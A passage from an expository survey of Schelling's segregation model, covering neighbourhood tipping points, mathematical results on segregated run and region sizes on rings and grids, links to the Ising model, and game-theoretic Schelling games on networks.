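Schelling used these curves to examine Morton Grodzins's account of tipping in American cities. Grodzins, a political scientist, wrote in 1957 that most white Americans had a tipping point, and cited 20% black residents as a common estimate for some eastern cities. He added that neighbourhoods rarely changed back once they began to turn from white to black. A study of Chicago in the 1940s found no mixed neighbourhood in which this change stopped or reversed. Schelling noted that such evidence did not show whether tipping had caused the change or only accelerated one that would have happened anyway.

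A neighbourhood has a limited number of houses. On the diagram, a full neighbourhood lies on the diagonal line joining an all-white neighbourhood to an all-black one. When it is full, black households can enter only as white households leave, whether through ordinary turnover or discontent.

Entry and departure can therefore have separate tipping points. Take 100 houses, 100 potential households of each group, and a top ratio of 5 for black households and 3 for white ones, and assume that the most tolerant households in each group are always the ones present. Black households will not stay until there are 20 of them, because the twentieth accepts four white households for each black one, which is the ratio at 80 to 20. Beyond that point, black households take houses as fast as these become available. The remaining white households are content until black households hold two-thirds of the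 houses, after which they leave faster than ordinary turnover.

If the neighbourhood starts all white, something else must bring in the first 20. Schelling's suggestions included a coordinated move, a few households entering by mistake, an organised effort, and a redrawn boundary that counts people who had lived just outside. Black households that don't mind being a very small minority might also move in over the years until there are enough to attract others. If some black households are willing to enter an all-white neighbourhood from the start, there is no entry threshold.

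In this example, white households start leaving rapidly at 67% black, although the median white household accepts only 60%. By then, the less tolerant households have already left, and those remaining will accept more than the median. A neighbourhood can also tip well below the median limit. Suppose that of 100 white households, 30 will leave if more than 5% of households are black, 50 if more than 20% are, and 20 if more than half are, and that black households fill every vacancy. The median limit is 20%, but the neighbourhood tips once the black share passes 5%. When the sixth black household arrives, the first 30 white households leave, which raises the black share to at least 30%. The next 50 then leave, followed by the last 20.

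Schelling concluded that even if most Americans could tolerate about 20%, tipping points would tend to lie elsewhere. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of tipping across many fields, makes the same point: the threshold depends on the spread of tolerance, the starting ratio and the rules of movement, not just on average or most common preferences. A survey of attitudes would therefore not be enough to locate a real neighbourhood's tipping point.

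A neighbourhood can also start to tip and then stop. If too few black households want to enter, white households may leave faster than others replace them, and some houses stand empty. Tipping may also stop because the least tolerant white households leave quickly while the others are much less willing to go. The change then slows to the pace of ordinary turnover until the black share reaches a second point, at which white households again begin leaving in large numbers.

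Tipping also depends on the boundary people have in mind. Fifteen black households are 30% of a block of 50 houses but 1.5% of a district of 1,000. If black households are willing to be 30% of a block, they may begin moving in quickly while hardly changing the district's ratio. White households may also leave if they judge by the block.

Expectations can lower the threshold further. Schelling cited a study of Russell Woods, a neighbourhood of about 700 houses surrounded by mixed areas. Black families bought a few houses there in 1955, and the third sale convinced residents that the neighbourhood would become mixed. A year later, black families had bought 40, and two years after that they held more than half. If people leave because of what they expect, they leave once enough newcomers have arrived to convince them, which can be far fewer than the number they would mind. Each departure then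 makes the prediction more believable. Schelling added that people have a reason to leave early only if they would lose by waiting, for example because their house would sell for less or take longer to sell.

Sharp neighbourhood boundaries can strengthen this effect by directing demand to a single place. If lenders and estate agents refuse to serve black buyers in all-white areas but relax this policy in a neighbourhood once a few have moved in, buyers turned away elsewhere will go there. White residents who expected such a concentration will then see it happen.

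### Locating the tipping point

The curves show when people start to leave, but crossing one does not necessarily tip a neighbourhood. For example, with equal groups and a = 5, a neighbourhood of 85 reds and 78 blues loses some reds, because the reds accept only about 64 blues. It then returns to 80–80.

Haw and Hogan therefore said that a neighbourhood tips when a disturbance moves it from one *basin of attraction* to another. A basin is the set of starting mixtures that lead to a particular stable outcome. The boundaries between basins pass through the unstable crossings of the curves, which in the equal-groups case are at about 95 of one group and 25 of the other. Haw and Hogan argued that Schelling had tacitly treated the curves themselves as the tipping points. But their own boundaries depend on the speeds of movement built into their equations. Schelling had already noted that the same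 starting mixture can lead to a different outcome if one group reacts faster than the other.

Tipping is hard to reverse in the model because a neighbourhood with only one group is at a stable outcome, and a few individual moves will not take it back across the basin boundary.

Extending the model to two neighbourhoods is harder. Schelling considered a case in which everyone must live in one of two areas and prefers the same one. With 100 reds, 50 blues and top ratios of 5, all the blues and some of the reds form a stable mixture in the preferred area. With two groups of 100, the 80–80 mixture disappears.

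Haw and Hogan (2019), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganised segregation in two neighbourhoods*, studied two neighbourhoods whose residents care only about the mixture where they live. They concluded that stable integration requires a small minority and high combined tolerance. But *Dynamical systems of self-organized segregation* found a major error in their equations. In the corrected version, any arrangement that keeps everyone within their tolerance limits is an equilibrium, so equilibria can form a continuous range. Small changes to the equations can then alter the outcome. Stable integration is possible only if people can also live outside both neighbourhoods. If they can, but cannot move directly between the two, each neighbourhood behaves as in the original single-neighbourhood model.

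### Tipping without thresholds

Schelling wondered whether an entire metropolitan area could tip. van Dissel, Pham and Merbis (2026), in *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes*, modelled an open city, where people arrive from outside and leave the city, so the numbers in each group can change. Each place on a grid is empty or holds a resident of one of two types, and both types follow identical rules. Each resident changes the rates at which people move in and out of the eight surrounding places, rather than acting on a threshold or a utility function. One effect, of strength r_c, draws in the resident's own type and pushes out the other. A second, of strength r_s, does the reverse.

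When r_c is larger than r_s, like residents cluster, but the two types can remain equally numerous. Above a higher critical value of r_c, one type comes to dominate the whole city, leaving the other in small islands. Chance decides which type it is. In an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbouring places, the critical value is

r_c* = 1/4 + 3r_s + T/8

where T is the basic rate of moving out divided by the basic rate of moving in. With T = 1 and r_s = 0.5, the formula gives about 1.9, but van Dissel and colleagues' simulations put the critical value at 3.8. The approximation correctly predicts that one type will take over but greatly underestimates the preference needed.

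The change is also continuous. Just above the critical value, one type has only a slight advantage, which grows as r_c increases. This tipping is caused by a change in preferences, whereas in Schelling's model a change in who lives in a neighbourhood can tip it all the way to a single group even if preferences stay the same.

Cao and Cortez (2026), in *Relocation without preference*, instead removed the choice of destination. Each neighbourhood has a fixed number of houses. A family leaves at a basic rate plus an amount that rises with the number of families of the other type in its neighbourhood, and moves to an empty house chosen at random from the whole city.

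If each neighbourhood has two houses and the basic rate is zero, mixed pairs keep breaking up while matching pairs never do. Cao and Cortez proved that mixed pairs disappear at an exponential rate. In large neighbourhoods with a zero basic rate, the two types leave in equal numbers, because each family leaves at a rate proportional to the number of neighbours of the other type. With 60 red families and 40 blue ones, for example, the total rates are proportional to 60 × 40 for red and 40 × 60 for blue. The two types also arrive in equal numbers, so the difference between their shares in each neighbourhood never changes. A city that starts segregated can remain so, but one that starts evenly mixed does not become segregated.

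Any basic rate above zero erodes these differences, because the larger group in a neighbourhood then loses more families. For two groups of equal size, Cao and Cortez proved that all the large neighbourhoods end up with the same mixture, and simulations suggested the same for unequal groups. But in Benenson and Hatna's checkerboard simulations, occasional moves made for unrelated reasons promoted segregation. Such moves mix the city when families land at random, but Benenson and Hatna's agents chose where to go, so each move gave them another chance to settle among their own type.

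## How large do the single-type regions grow?

The clusters in Schelling's first row averaged about 12 people, but a row of 70 is too short to show whether clusters would grow with the city or stay the size of a few neighbourhoods. Mathematicians have answered much of this question for simplified versions of the model, in which dissatisfied agents act at random instead of seeking the best place.

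These versions fill every place on a ring or a wrapped board, choose each agent's type by coin toss, and then apply one of two rules. Under the *swap* rule, two discontent agents of opposite types exchange places, so the number of each type stays fixed. Under the *type-change* rule, a discontent agent switches type, which represents a household leaving the city and one of the other type taking its home. Neither is Schelling's rule. The papers also count the agent as part of its own neighbourhood, so with w = 4 and τ = 1/2 an agent is content only if at least five of the nine agents there, including itself, are of its type.

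### A ring where everyone wants half

In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012) studied random swaps on a ring with τ = 1/2. They proved that on a large ring the swaps almost certainly stop, and that the average run of like agents is then at most a constant times w². This bound does not depend on the ring's size, so a larger city has more runs rather than longer ones.

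Their proof depends on what they called a *firewall*, a run of at least w + 1 agents of one type. With w = 4, five stars in a row form a firewall. Each star has the other four within its window, so it is content whoever lives outside the run. None of the five will ever move, so no run of zeros can pass through them. To limit the length of runs, it is enough to show that firewalls of both types form fairly close to every agent.

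Firewalls grow out of chance imbalances. However large w is, there is a fixed chance that stars outnumber zeros by more than √w in every agent's neighbourhood in a random stretch a few windows long. The zeros in that stretch are discontent, and stars replace them as they leave. But the surplus disappears if enough stars just outside the stretch leave first.

The race between these departures resembles an election in which votes are counted in random order. If one candidate receives a votes and the other b, with a > b, the first leads throughout the count with probability (a − b)/(a + b). Here the lead is about √w out of a total of order w, so the stars win the race at one end of the stretch with probability about 1/√w, and at both ends with probability about 1/w. At least one firewall is therefore likely to form among a few times w such stretches. Each stretch is a few times w long, so the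 distance to a firewall is of order w².

Swaps complicate the argument because they link distant parts of the ring. If discontent stars outnumbered discontent zeros, each discontent zero would be more likely to swap. Brandt and colleagues showed that the two numbers stay nearly equal until very late in the process, so each stretch of the ring behaves almost as it would if individuals changed type instead of swapping.

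*Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that later work reduced the bound from w² to a constant times w, which is the best possible. In an example from Hayes (2013) with w = 4, 120 agents begin in 60 runs and end in 8, with an average length of 15, close to what Schelling found by hand.

### Why a lower threshold can produce longer runs

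*Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, 2013) extended the analysis of swaps on a ring to nearly every threshold. Its results hold when w is large and the ring is much larger than w.

| Threshold | Final state of the ring under swaps |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Almost nobody has moved |
| Between about 0.353 and 1/2 | Nearly everyone is in a run whose length is exponential in w |
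| Exactly 1/2 | Runs average at most a constant times w |
| Above 1/2 | Each type occupies one unbroken run |

Doubling the window w quadruples a run length of w² but squares a run length of e^(w/d), where d is a constant that depends on τ. When w is large, agents who accept being in a 40% minority therefore end up in far longer runs than agents who insist on half.

The constant 0.353 comes from comparing two rare events in the random starting row: a discontent agent, who can start a change, and a *stable interval*, which can stop one. A stable interval is a stretch of w + 1 places with enough agents of one type that they keep each other content whatever happens outside. For example, if w = 4 and τ = 0.4, each agent needs four of the nine agents in its neighbourhood, counting itself, to be of its own type, so any five consecutive places with four stars form a stable interval.

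For an agent to be discontent, more than a share 1 − τ of its roughly 2w neighbours must be of the other type. For a stretch to be stable, about a share 2τ of its w places must be of one type. Both probabilities shrink exponentially as w grows. The probability of a discontent agent divided by that of a stable interval is roughly

[(1/2 − τ)^(1 − 2τ) / (1 − τ)^(2 − 2τ)]^w

leaving out factors that grow or shrink only as powers of w. The expression in brackets equals 1 at τ ≈ 0.3531. At τ = 0.3 it is about 0.87, so with w = 100 discontent agents are about two million times rarer than stable intervals. At τ = 0.4 it is about 1.16, and they are about four million times more common.

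Below the constant, an agent chosen at random almost certainly has stable intervals of both types on each side, closer than any discontent agent. Changes that start further away cannot get past them. Above it, the process unfolds very differently:

1. Discontent agents are still very rare, so the nearest ones to any given agent are an exponential distance away. There are no stable intervals in between.
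2. Suppose one of these discontent agents is a zero in a neighbourhood with too many stars. When a star replaces it, the surplus grows, and other zeros nearby may become discontent. The changes either soon die out or continue until the whole neighbourhood is a firewall of stars. The chance of a firewall does not shrink to nothing as w grows.
3. The firewall then spreads. A zero just beyond its end has w stars on one side, so it can be content only if it and the next w places on the other side form a stable interval of zeros. Otherwise it leaves, and a star extends the firewall by one place.
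4. Since stable intervals are so rare, the firewall keeps growing until it reaches one that grew from some other distant starting point.

The runs are long because their starting points are far apart. Raising τ towards 1/2 makes discontent agents more common, which brings the starting points closer together. An agent is discontent at the start with probability roughly e^(−(1 − 2τ)²w). With w = 500, that is about one in 500 million at τ = 0.40 and one in 150 at τ = 0.45. Barmpalias and colleagues proved that, for any two thresholds in this range, the higher one almost certainly gives shorter runs when w is large enough. Robert Kleinberg, who co-wrote the paper on τ = 1/2, told Hayes that at this threshold small-scale segregation happens first and creates a stable structure that stops runs from growing further.

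The contrast between thresholds of 1/2 and slightly less than 1/2 does not apply to small neighbourhoods. With w = 4, thresholds of 0.49 and 0.50 both require five of nine, so they give the same rule. They first differ at w = 25, where they require 25 and 26 of 51. For a fixed window, Barmpalias and colleagues describe a smooth fall in run length as τ rises to 1/2. The difference between exponential and slower growth appears only as the window grows.

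When the threshold is above 1/2 and w is large enough that an agent needs more than a bare majority of its own type in its neighbourhood, two adjacent agents of opposite types cannot both be content, so every boundary has a discontent agent beside it. Barmpalias and colleagues allowed discontent agents to swap if neither lost like neighbours, and showed that some sequence of such swaps always leads to complete separation. Random swaps will eventually follow such a sequence, but the argument does not show how soon. The agents at the two remaining boundaries may stay discontent and keep swapping, but this only shifts the runs around the ring.

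### From the ring to the board

In two dimensions, a boundary is a line that can bend, and a growing region can go around an obstacle. Immorlica and colleagues proved that exponential growth still occurs under type changes on a wrapped board when τ is slightly below 1/2. If τ = (1 − ε)/2, the average radius of the single-type square around an agent is about e^(cε²w²), where c is a constant. The exponent contains w² instead of w because the neighbourhood is now a square of (2w + 1)² agents, and a given imbalance becomes exponentially rarer as the number of agents grows.

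On the board, most agents who are discontent at the start set off only a few changes nearby. Large regions grow from nodes that Immorlica and colleagues called *viral*, whose neighbourhoods are slightly more unbalanced. If τ = 0.45, an agent is discontent when more than 55% of its neighbourhood is of the other type, and the threshold for a viral node is 55.5%. This small excess is usually enough for the changes to spread outwards in a diamond until a block of the board is all one type. The block then makes the minority in neighbouring blocks discontent.

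The remaining difficulty is that regions of the other type are growing at the same time. Immorlica and colleagues compared the process with first-passage percolation, a model in which an infection takes a random time to pass from each point to the next. They used the comparison to limit how fast a region can grow and how fast opposing changes can approach. If the viral node nearest a given agent is much closer than any discontent agent of the opposite type, the region growing from that node reaches the agent first, and by then it is too large to be broken up.

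Omidvar and Franceschetti (2017), in *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid*, widened the range of thresholds, proving that single-type regions have an average size exponential in the number of agents in a neighbourhood when τ is between about 0.433 and 1/2. In their proof, a ring-shaped firewall surrounds an early cluster, and every agent inside it ends up the same type. When τ is lower, agents are more tolerant, and this construction can fail because too few become discontent. For τ between about 0.344 and 0.433, they therefore built the firewall from many smaller blocks. The region inside may keep small pockets of the other type, but that type's share of the region becomes negligible as neighbourhoods grow.

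The same results hold symmetrically for τ above 1/2, up to about 0.567 for single-type regions and 0.656 for almost single-type ones. This is because Omidvar and Franceschetti's agents change type only if this makes them content. At τ = 0.55, an agent in an evenly split neighbourhood is discontent, but changing type would not make it content. It changes only when the other type makes up at least about 55% of its neighbourhood, just as an agent with τ = 0.45 would.

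*Improved Intolerance Intervals and Size Bounds for a Schelling-Type Spin System* (Omidvar and Franceschetti, 2018) shows that, for thresholds between about 0.433 and 0.567 except 1/2 itself, any given agent almost certainly ends up in an exponentially large region. The large average size is therefore not due to a few enormous regions. Region size also has an exponential upper limit, because large regions of both types form within that distance, so a big enough board never becomes all one type. For almost single-type regions, the 2017 result concerns only the average. The case τ = 1/2, the first to be solved on the ring, was still open on the board when the 2018 paper was written.

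Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2015) showed in *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* that most agents on the board never change type if both types have thresholds below 1/4. Combined with the exponential regions just below 1/2, this means that segregation on the board, as on the ring, first rises and then falls as agents become more demanding.

Barmpalias and colleagues mainly studied types with different thresholds. They found that one type takes over nearly the whole board unless both thresholds are too low or too high for much to happen. The less demanding type generally has the advantage because its members are less often discontent and so less likely to be replaced. In simulations, the type with threshold 0.3 took over almost everywhere against a type with 0.4, and the type with 0.4 took over completely against a type with 0.6. The change from a static board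 to a takeover occurs near a threshold of 0.365 in two dimensions and 0.390 in three, with small gaps around these values where nothing is proved. A takeover could not happen under swaps, because they keep the number of each type fixed.

One type can also take over if the initial shares are unequal. Omidvar and Franceschetti cite a theorem by Fontes and colleagues for the case where agents change type, τ = 1/2, and the neighbourhood size is small and fixed. If one type's initial share exceeds some critical value between 1/2 and 1, only that type survives.

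Small changes to the rules can matter as much as the threshold. On a ring with τ = 0.7, the starting pattern stays almost unchanged if agents change type only when this makes them content. If they may also change whenever this does not reduce their number of like neighbours, the whole ring eventually becomes one type, as Barmpalias and colleagues showed in 2013. Hayes finds such sensitivity worrying in a model of human behaviour, and adds that Schelling's rule of moving to the nearest suitable place sometimes seems to give very different results from random moves.

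### When agents sometimes act against their preferences

Firewalls are permanent only if content agents never move. If agents occasionally make moves that leave them worse off, any placement can eventually lead to any other, and the process has a single long-run distribution over placements. Studies of stochastic stability find that when such moves are very rare, this distribution concentrates on completely segregated placements.

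The *mixing time* is how long the process takes to approach this distribution from any starting point. Bhakta, Miracle and Randall, in *Clustering and Mixing Times for Segregation Models on Z2*, analysed it for a broad class of rules for how an agent's neighbours affect its desire to move. They found that if the bias towards one's own type is weak enough, the city mixes rapidly and stays integrated under every rule in the class. They also proved that a strong bias segregates the city and makes mixing take exponential time under two kinds of rule: those where every departure of a like neighbour makes an agent more likely to move, and threshold rules with τ above 1/2.

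Under strong bias, nearly everyone is of the same type in the long run. The other type could take over only if the city passed through placements with a long boundary between the two types, which the bias makes extremely unlikely. The long-run distribution can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in any realistic time. Immorlica and colleagues cite Möbius and Rosenblat's observation that such processes quickly reach a moderately segregated state and can stay there for an exponential number of steps before separating completely.

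### Magnets and surface tension

Physicists had studied a close relative of these models long before Schelling. The Ising model of magnetism places a spin, pointing up or down, at each point of a grid. Neighbouring spins that agree have lower energy, and at zero temperature a spin never flips if that would raise the energy. If up and down stand for the two types of agent, the zero-temperature model follows the type-change rule with τ = 1/2, under which each agent adopts the majority type around it. Large areas of agreeing spins correspond to segregated neighbourhoods.

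The correspondence has limits. When the two types have different thresholds, a move can raise the energy as well as lower it, so the usual energy formula no longer works (Barmpalias et al., 2015).

In 2006, Vinković and Kirman compared segregation in Schelling's model to surface tension. On a checkerboard filled with large blocks of each type, an agent on a straight edge of its block has five like neighbours out of eight, while one at a corner has three. With τ = 1/2, the agent on the edge is content and the one at the corner is not. Corners therefore wear away while straight boundaries last, much as surface tension smooths a drop of liquid.

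Empty places make other outcomes possible, and a *phase diagram* shows which outcome occurs for each combination of threshold and vacancy rate. *Jamming and pattern formation in models of segregation* (Rogers and McKane, 2012) replaces the individual squares with districts that each hold many agents, which makes it possible to derive equations for the process. These equations show a jamming transition when few places are empty. When the districts are arranged in space, an even mixture can also become unstable and break up into a pattern.

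High thresholds can keep agents constantly moving on a board with vacancies. Hayes describes a standard simulation in which discontent agents move to a random empty square, whether or not it is better. At τ = 0.75, each type gathered in one large region, with empty squares between the regions. At τ = 0.76, agents were still moving after 100,000 iterations and the board remained mixed.

The change from a mixed board to a segregated one may be a *critical point* like that of the Ising model, where distant parts of the system become correlated and fluctuations follow mathematical laws shared by many different systems. *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model* (2009) reported values close to those of the Ising model, using boards of up to 60 by 60 squares.

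In *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, Rifaki (2026) repeated the test on boards of up to 320 by 320, with 90% of squares occupied and discontent agents moving to random empty squares. Segregation rose steeply around τ = 0.275. This point did not shift as the board grew, and fluctuations shrank as they would if separate parts of the board were nearly independent. Rifaki also failed to reproduce the Ising-like values on boards of the size used in the earlier test.

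Rifaki attributes the rise to short chains of moves. At τ = 0.30, each departure makes an average of 0.37 other agents discontent, so a chain contains about 1/(1 − 0.37) = 1.6 moves. When Rifaki moved single agents on settled boards, chain lengths matched this formula to within 15% for thresholds up to 0.325. But many more chains start as the threshold rises, because more agents are discontent at the start. Between τ = 0.25 and τ = 0.30, the estimated share of agents displaced rises from 9% to 28%.

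The steepness also reflects how few shares are possible with up to eight neighbours, only 23. For example, runs with the same starting board and random choices are identical for all thresholds between 1/4 and 2/7.

The comparison of fluctuations is weaker evidence than it appears, because Rifaki's segregation index is based on the average like-neighbour share, which corresponds to energy in the Ising model. Rifaki looked for rapid growth in fluctuations, which is a property of magnetisation. Energy fluctuations grow only very slowly with board size, even at the critical point. The distance over which the mix of types stayed correlated is better evidence. It remained between about three and six squares, with no peak near the transition.

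The theorems for type changes show that large regions form at thresholds well below 1/2, growing from starting points so rare that a small board may have none. On 40 by 40 boards, Rifaki found that the threshold at which segregation appeared rose from 0.25 with eight neighbours to 0.40 with 168, and extrapolated that it would approach 1/2 as neighbourhoods widened further. But in Rifaki's data for 168 neighbours, the threshold fell from 0.404 to 0.367 as the board's side grew from 40 to 160, as one would expect if larger boards were more likely to contain these rare starting points.

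Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, raised the different objection that the analogy with physical clustering explains little about the social causes of segregation. They argued that understanding the process requires studying how people choose where to live, and pointed to increasingly detailed surveys of the neighbourhoods people prefer. The objection does not affect the theorems, which follow from their assumptions whatever the agents represent.

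## What do agents maximise in the graph versions?

The rings and boards in these theorems represent physical space, but people also have social neighbours, such as colleagues and friends, and two groups can share a street while hardly mixing socially. *Segregation in networks* (Fagiolo, Valente and Vriend, 2007) therefore moves Schelling's agents from a board to networks of other shapes. A vertex might stand for a job, for example, and someone who fills a vacancy exchanges their old working contacts for those of the new job. The simulations also test whether segregation in Schelling's model came from the rigid layout of the board or from the agents' preferences and moves.

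Fagiolo and colleagues used boards with four or eight neighbours per square, and random networks with and without equal degrees. They also used small-world networks, made by redirecting about a fifth of a board's edges to random vertices, and scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most vertices have few. Each network had 100 vertices, about 30 of them empty. At each step, one randomly chosen agent compared its own vertex with every empty one. A vertex was worth 1 if at least half the neighbours there were of the agent's type, and 0 otherwise. The agent picked at random among the highest-valued vertices, so it might move even if its own vertex was already worth 1.

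Fagiolo and colleagues measured how far the number of links between the two types fell below the number expected by chance. All six kinds of network ended up far more segregated than random placements, and to a similar degree. The boards scored slightly higher, but the gap shrank on a second measure, on which an agent scores higher if its neighbours are segregated too. When satisfied agents stayed put and others could move only to adjacent vertices, segregation fell, mainly on the boards. Fagiolo and colleagues concluded that agents' preferences and moves explain the segregation, and that new links between communities would do little to reduce it unless they also changed what people want.

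Other work suggests that the network matters more. Molitor, in *Strategic Residential Segregation*, analysed a single round in which all agents simultaneously adopt the majority type among their neighbours. If edges join points that are close together in space, the expected share of edges between like agents exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount. If each edge forms independently of the others, that share is at most one half plus an amount that vanishes as the graph grows. Adjacent agents in the spatial graph tend to share many neighbours, so they often adopt the same type. One round is a much weaker test than thousands of moves, but Molitor's simulations of repeated moves also indicate that strong segregation needs a spatial layout. The network may also affect where segregation occurs. Gandica, Gargiulo and Carletti (2015), in *Can topology reshape segregation patterns?*, placed many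 agents at each vertex and found that the network's shape determined where the segregated patterns appeared.

Fagiolo and colleagues also found that segregation fell as agents had more links, because one neighbour's move then changes an agent's share by less. Laurie and Jaggi had found the opposite for agents who wanted half. Network size may explain the difference. With 24 links, an agent is linked to almost a quarter of a 100-vertex network, which leaves little room for separate neighbourhoods. Fagiolo and colleagues tried larger networks, but they increased the number of links in proportion, so we cannot tell from those runs whether network size explains the difference.

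Some of their runs never reached a stable state because a few agents kept switching among a small set of places. An agent that chooses at random among equally good vertices can do this forever. Later games allow an agent to move only if the move makes it strictly better off, so they need a precise definition of "better off".

### A utility that stops rising

Chauhan and colleagues gave each agent a cost that depends on its like-neighbour share s:

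cost = max(0, τ − s)

An isolated agent pays τ, the same as an agent with only unlike neighbours. The cost equals τ − min(τ, s), so an agent that minimises it is also maximising

utility = min(τ, s)

with a utility of 0 for an isolated agent. Molitor divides this by τ so that every content agent has a utility of 1, which does not affect which moves are improvements. Lenzner (2025), in *Dynamics of Schelling Games*, still uses the original cost.

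```
utility
  1 |                       +   τ = 1
    |                    +
    |                 +
    |              +
1/2 |           *************   τ = 1/2
    |        *
    |     *
    |  *
  0 *------------------------
    0    1/4   1/2   3/4    1
      like-neighbour share
```

The two curves coincide up to a share of 1/2. Above that, the agent with τ = 1/2 gains nothing more, while the agent with τ = 1 keeps gaining. Suppose an agent is at vertex u, and vertices v and w are empty:

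| Vertex | Like neighbours | Share | Utility if τ = 1/2 | Utility if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| v | 3 of 5 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| w | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

With τ = 1/2, the agent gains equally by jumping to v or w, and then stays there. With τ = 1, it prefers w, so if it jumps to v first, it will still want to move to w.

Schelling's agent with τ = 1/2 would go to whichever of v and w was nearer. It also differs from the threshold maximiser when no empty vertex is satisfactory. If the only empty vertex offered a share of 1/3, the threshold maximiser would leave u for it, while Schelling's agent would presumably stay. This second difference determined whether very demanding agents segregated in the simulations by Boke and colleagues.

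The game also allows any improving move to come next, so a theorem that movement must end covers every order of moves. Chauhan and colleagues report that their simulations nevertheless look very similar to Schelling's results. With 5,000 agents of each type and τ = 1/2, their sample equilibria are clearly segregated.

*Schelling Games on Graphs* drops the threshold, which amounts to setting τ = 1, and much of the later work does the same. The paper does so because the threshold model is hard to analyse, and earlier positive results covered only special cases of the utility function and very regular networks. Schelling's result was surprising because his agents had only mild preferences. Without the threshold, an agent with seven like neighbours out of eight would still move to have eight out of eight, so it would be unsurprising for such agents to separate. The interesting questions about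 these games are instead whether agents stop moving and how well off they are when they do.

Any equilibrium for τ = 1 is also an equilibrium for every lower threshold on the same graph, because a move that raises min(τ, s) must also raise s and would therefore be an improving move at τ = 1. The converse does not hold, since an agent with τ = 1/2 may be content in a place that an agent with τ = 1 would leave.

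### Swaps and jumps

In a *swap game*, let p be a placement and p′ the placement after agents i and j exchange vertices. The swap is an improving move if

uᵢ(p′) > uᵢ(p) and uⱼ(p′) > uⱼ(p)

where uᵢ is the utility of agent i. A swap equilibrium is a placement in which at least one of these inequalities fails for every pair.

In a *jump game*, a move needs to benefit only the agent that makes it, so a jump equilibrium is an ordinary *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In a swap game, every vertex is occupied, so no agent can move alone and every placement would count as a Nash equilibrium. The smallest possible change is a swap between two agents, and both must gain from it because neither can force the other to move. An agent that would gain a great deal also cannot compensate a reluctant partner. Chauhan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier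 game by Zhang, in which agents can transfer utility and a swap may leave one or both of them worse off.

Suppose there are two types, and an A with share s swaps places with a non-adjacent B with share t. The A's new share is 1 − t, the fraction of As among the B's old neighbours, and the B's new share is likewise 1 − s. Each agent's share therefore rises exactly when s + t < 1. If τ = 1, this means that either both agents gain or neither does.

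With a lower threshold, one agent may have no reason to agree to a swap. Suppose τ = 1/2, and a swap would raise the A's share from s = 1/4 to 2/5 and the B's from t = 3/5 to 3/4. The B is already content, so its utility would stay at 1/2 and it would refuse. If τ were 1, both would agree. If τ is at most 1/2, s + t is always below 1 for two discontent agents, so they will swap if they are not adjacent.

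Adjacent agents gain less from swapping because each remains an unlike neighbour of the other. If an A and a B each have one like neighbour out of three, swapping raises both shares to 2/3 if the agents are not adjacent, but leaves them at 1/3 if they are. Molitor also studies a local version of the game in which only adjacent agents may swap. Every swap equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the local game, but the local game can have others.

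In jump games, empty places do not count towards the share, so an agent with one like neighbour and seven empty places around it has a share of 1, the same as an agent with eight like neighbours. On a regular graph with every place full, a higher share always means more like neighbours. With empty places, an agent may raise its share from 3/8 to 1/2 by leaving a vertex with three like neighbours out of eight for one with one like and one unlike neighbour, even though it then has two fewer like neighbours. An agent's departure can also isolate a neighbour, which cuts that neighbour's utility to 0 even if it was content before.

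### Favourite places, stubborn agents and more types

Chauhan and colleagues also let agents care about location. Each agent has a favourite vertex, and its cost becomes a pair of numbers. The first is the cost already defined, and the second is one plus the agent's distance from its favourite vertex. Agents compare the second numbers only when the first are equal, so a better location can't make up for a worse neighbourhood.

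This allows swaps that the basic game rules out. In one of the paper's examples, τ is 0.3 and two agents have the same favourite vertex. One lives there but has no neighbours of its own type, at a cost of (0.3, 1). The other is content but three steps away, at a cost of (0, 4). Swapping gives the first agent a better neighbourhood, at a cost of (0.05, 4), and the second a better location, at a cost of (0, 1). Two content agents of the same type may also swap if each gets closer to its favourite vertex, whereas in the basic game neither would gain from such a swap.

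*Schelling Games on Graphs* treats attachment to a place differently, by dividing agents into two kinds. *Strategic* agents jump whenever this raises their share. *Stubborn* agents never leave their chosen vertices, but they still count as neighbours for everyone else. They represent residents who will not move even if they no longer like the mix of people nearby.

With more than two types, there are two natural ways to define the share, which Echzell, Friedrich and colleagues (2019) call *one-versus-all* and *one-versus-one* in *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation*. The one-versus-all share is the fraction of all an agent's neighbours that are of its own type, while the one-versus-one share counts only neighbours of its own type and of the largest other group. If an agent's eight neighbours include three of its own type, two each of a second and third type, and one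 of a fourth, its one-versus-all share is 3/8 and its one-versus-one share is 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. With τ = 1/2, it is discontent under the first definition and content under the second. Echzell and colleagues consider the second more natural, because a minority may care mainly about whether some other group dominates.

A third type also breaks the symmetry between swapping agents, even if τ = 1. Suppose an agent of type A has one A and three C neighbours, and a distant agent of type B has two A and two C neighbours. The A agent would gain from a swap, but the B agent would still have no neighbours of its own type, so it has no reason to agree.

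*Schelling Games on Graphs* also considers games that replace types with a separate social network, which determines who is friends with whom. Agents want a high share of friends among their neighbours. Ordinary types are the special case in which the social network consists of separate groups whose members are all friends with one another.

### Counting oneself, and counting heads

An agent with one like neighbour and no others has the same share as an agent with ten. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2020), in *Modified Schelling Games*, considered this unrealistic and added the agent itself to the number of neighbours, but not to the number of like ones. *Schelling Games on Graphs* suggests a different change, in which the agent counts itself in both numbers. The aim there is to let an agent prefer being alone to being surrounded by the other type. The three definitions rank places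 differently:

| Neighbours | Like / all | Like / (all + 1) | (Like + 1) / (all + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 by convention | 0 | 1 |
| 1 like | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 like | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 like, 2 unlike | 1/2 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 unlike | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

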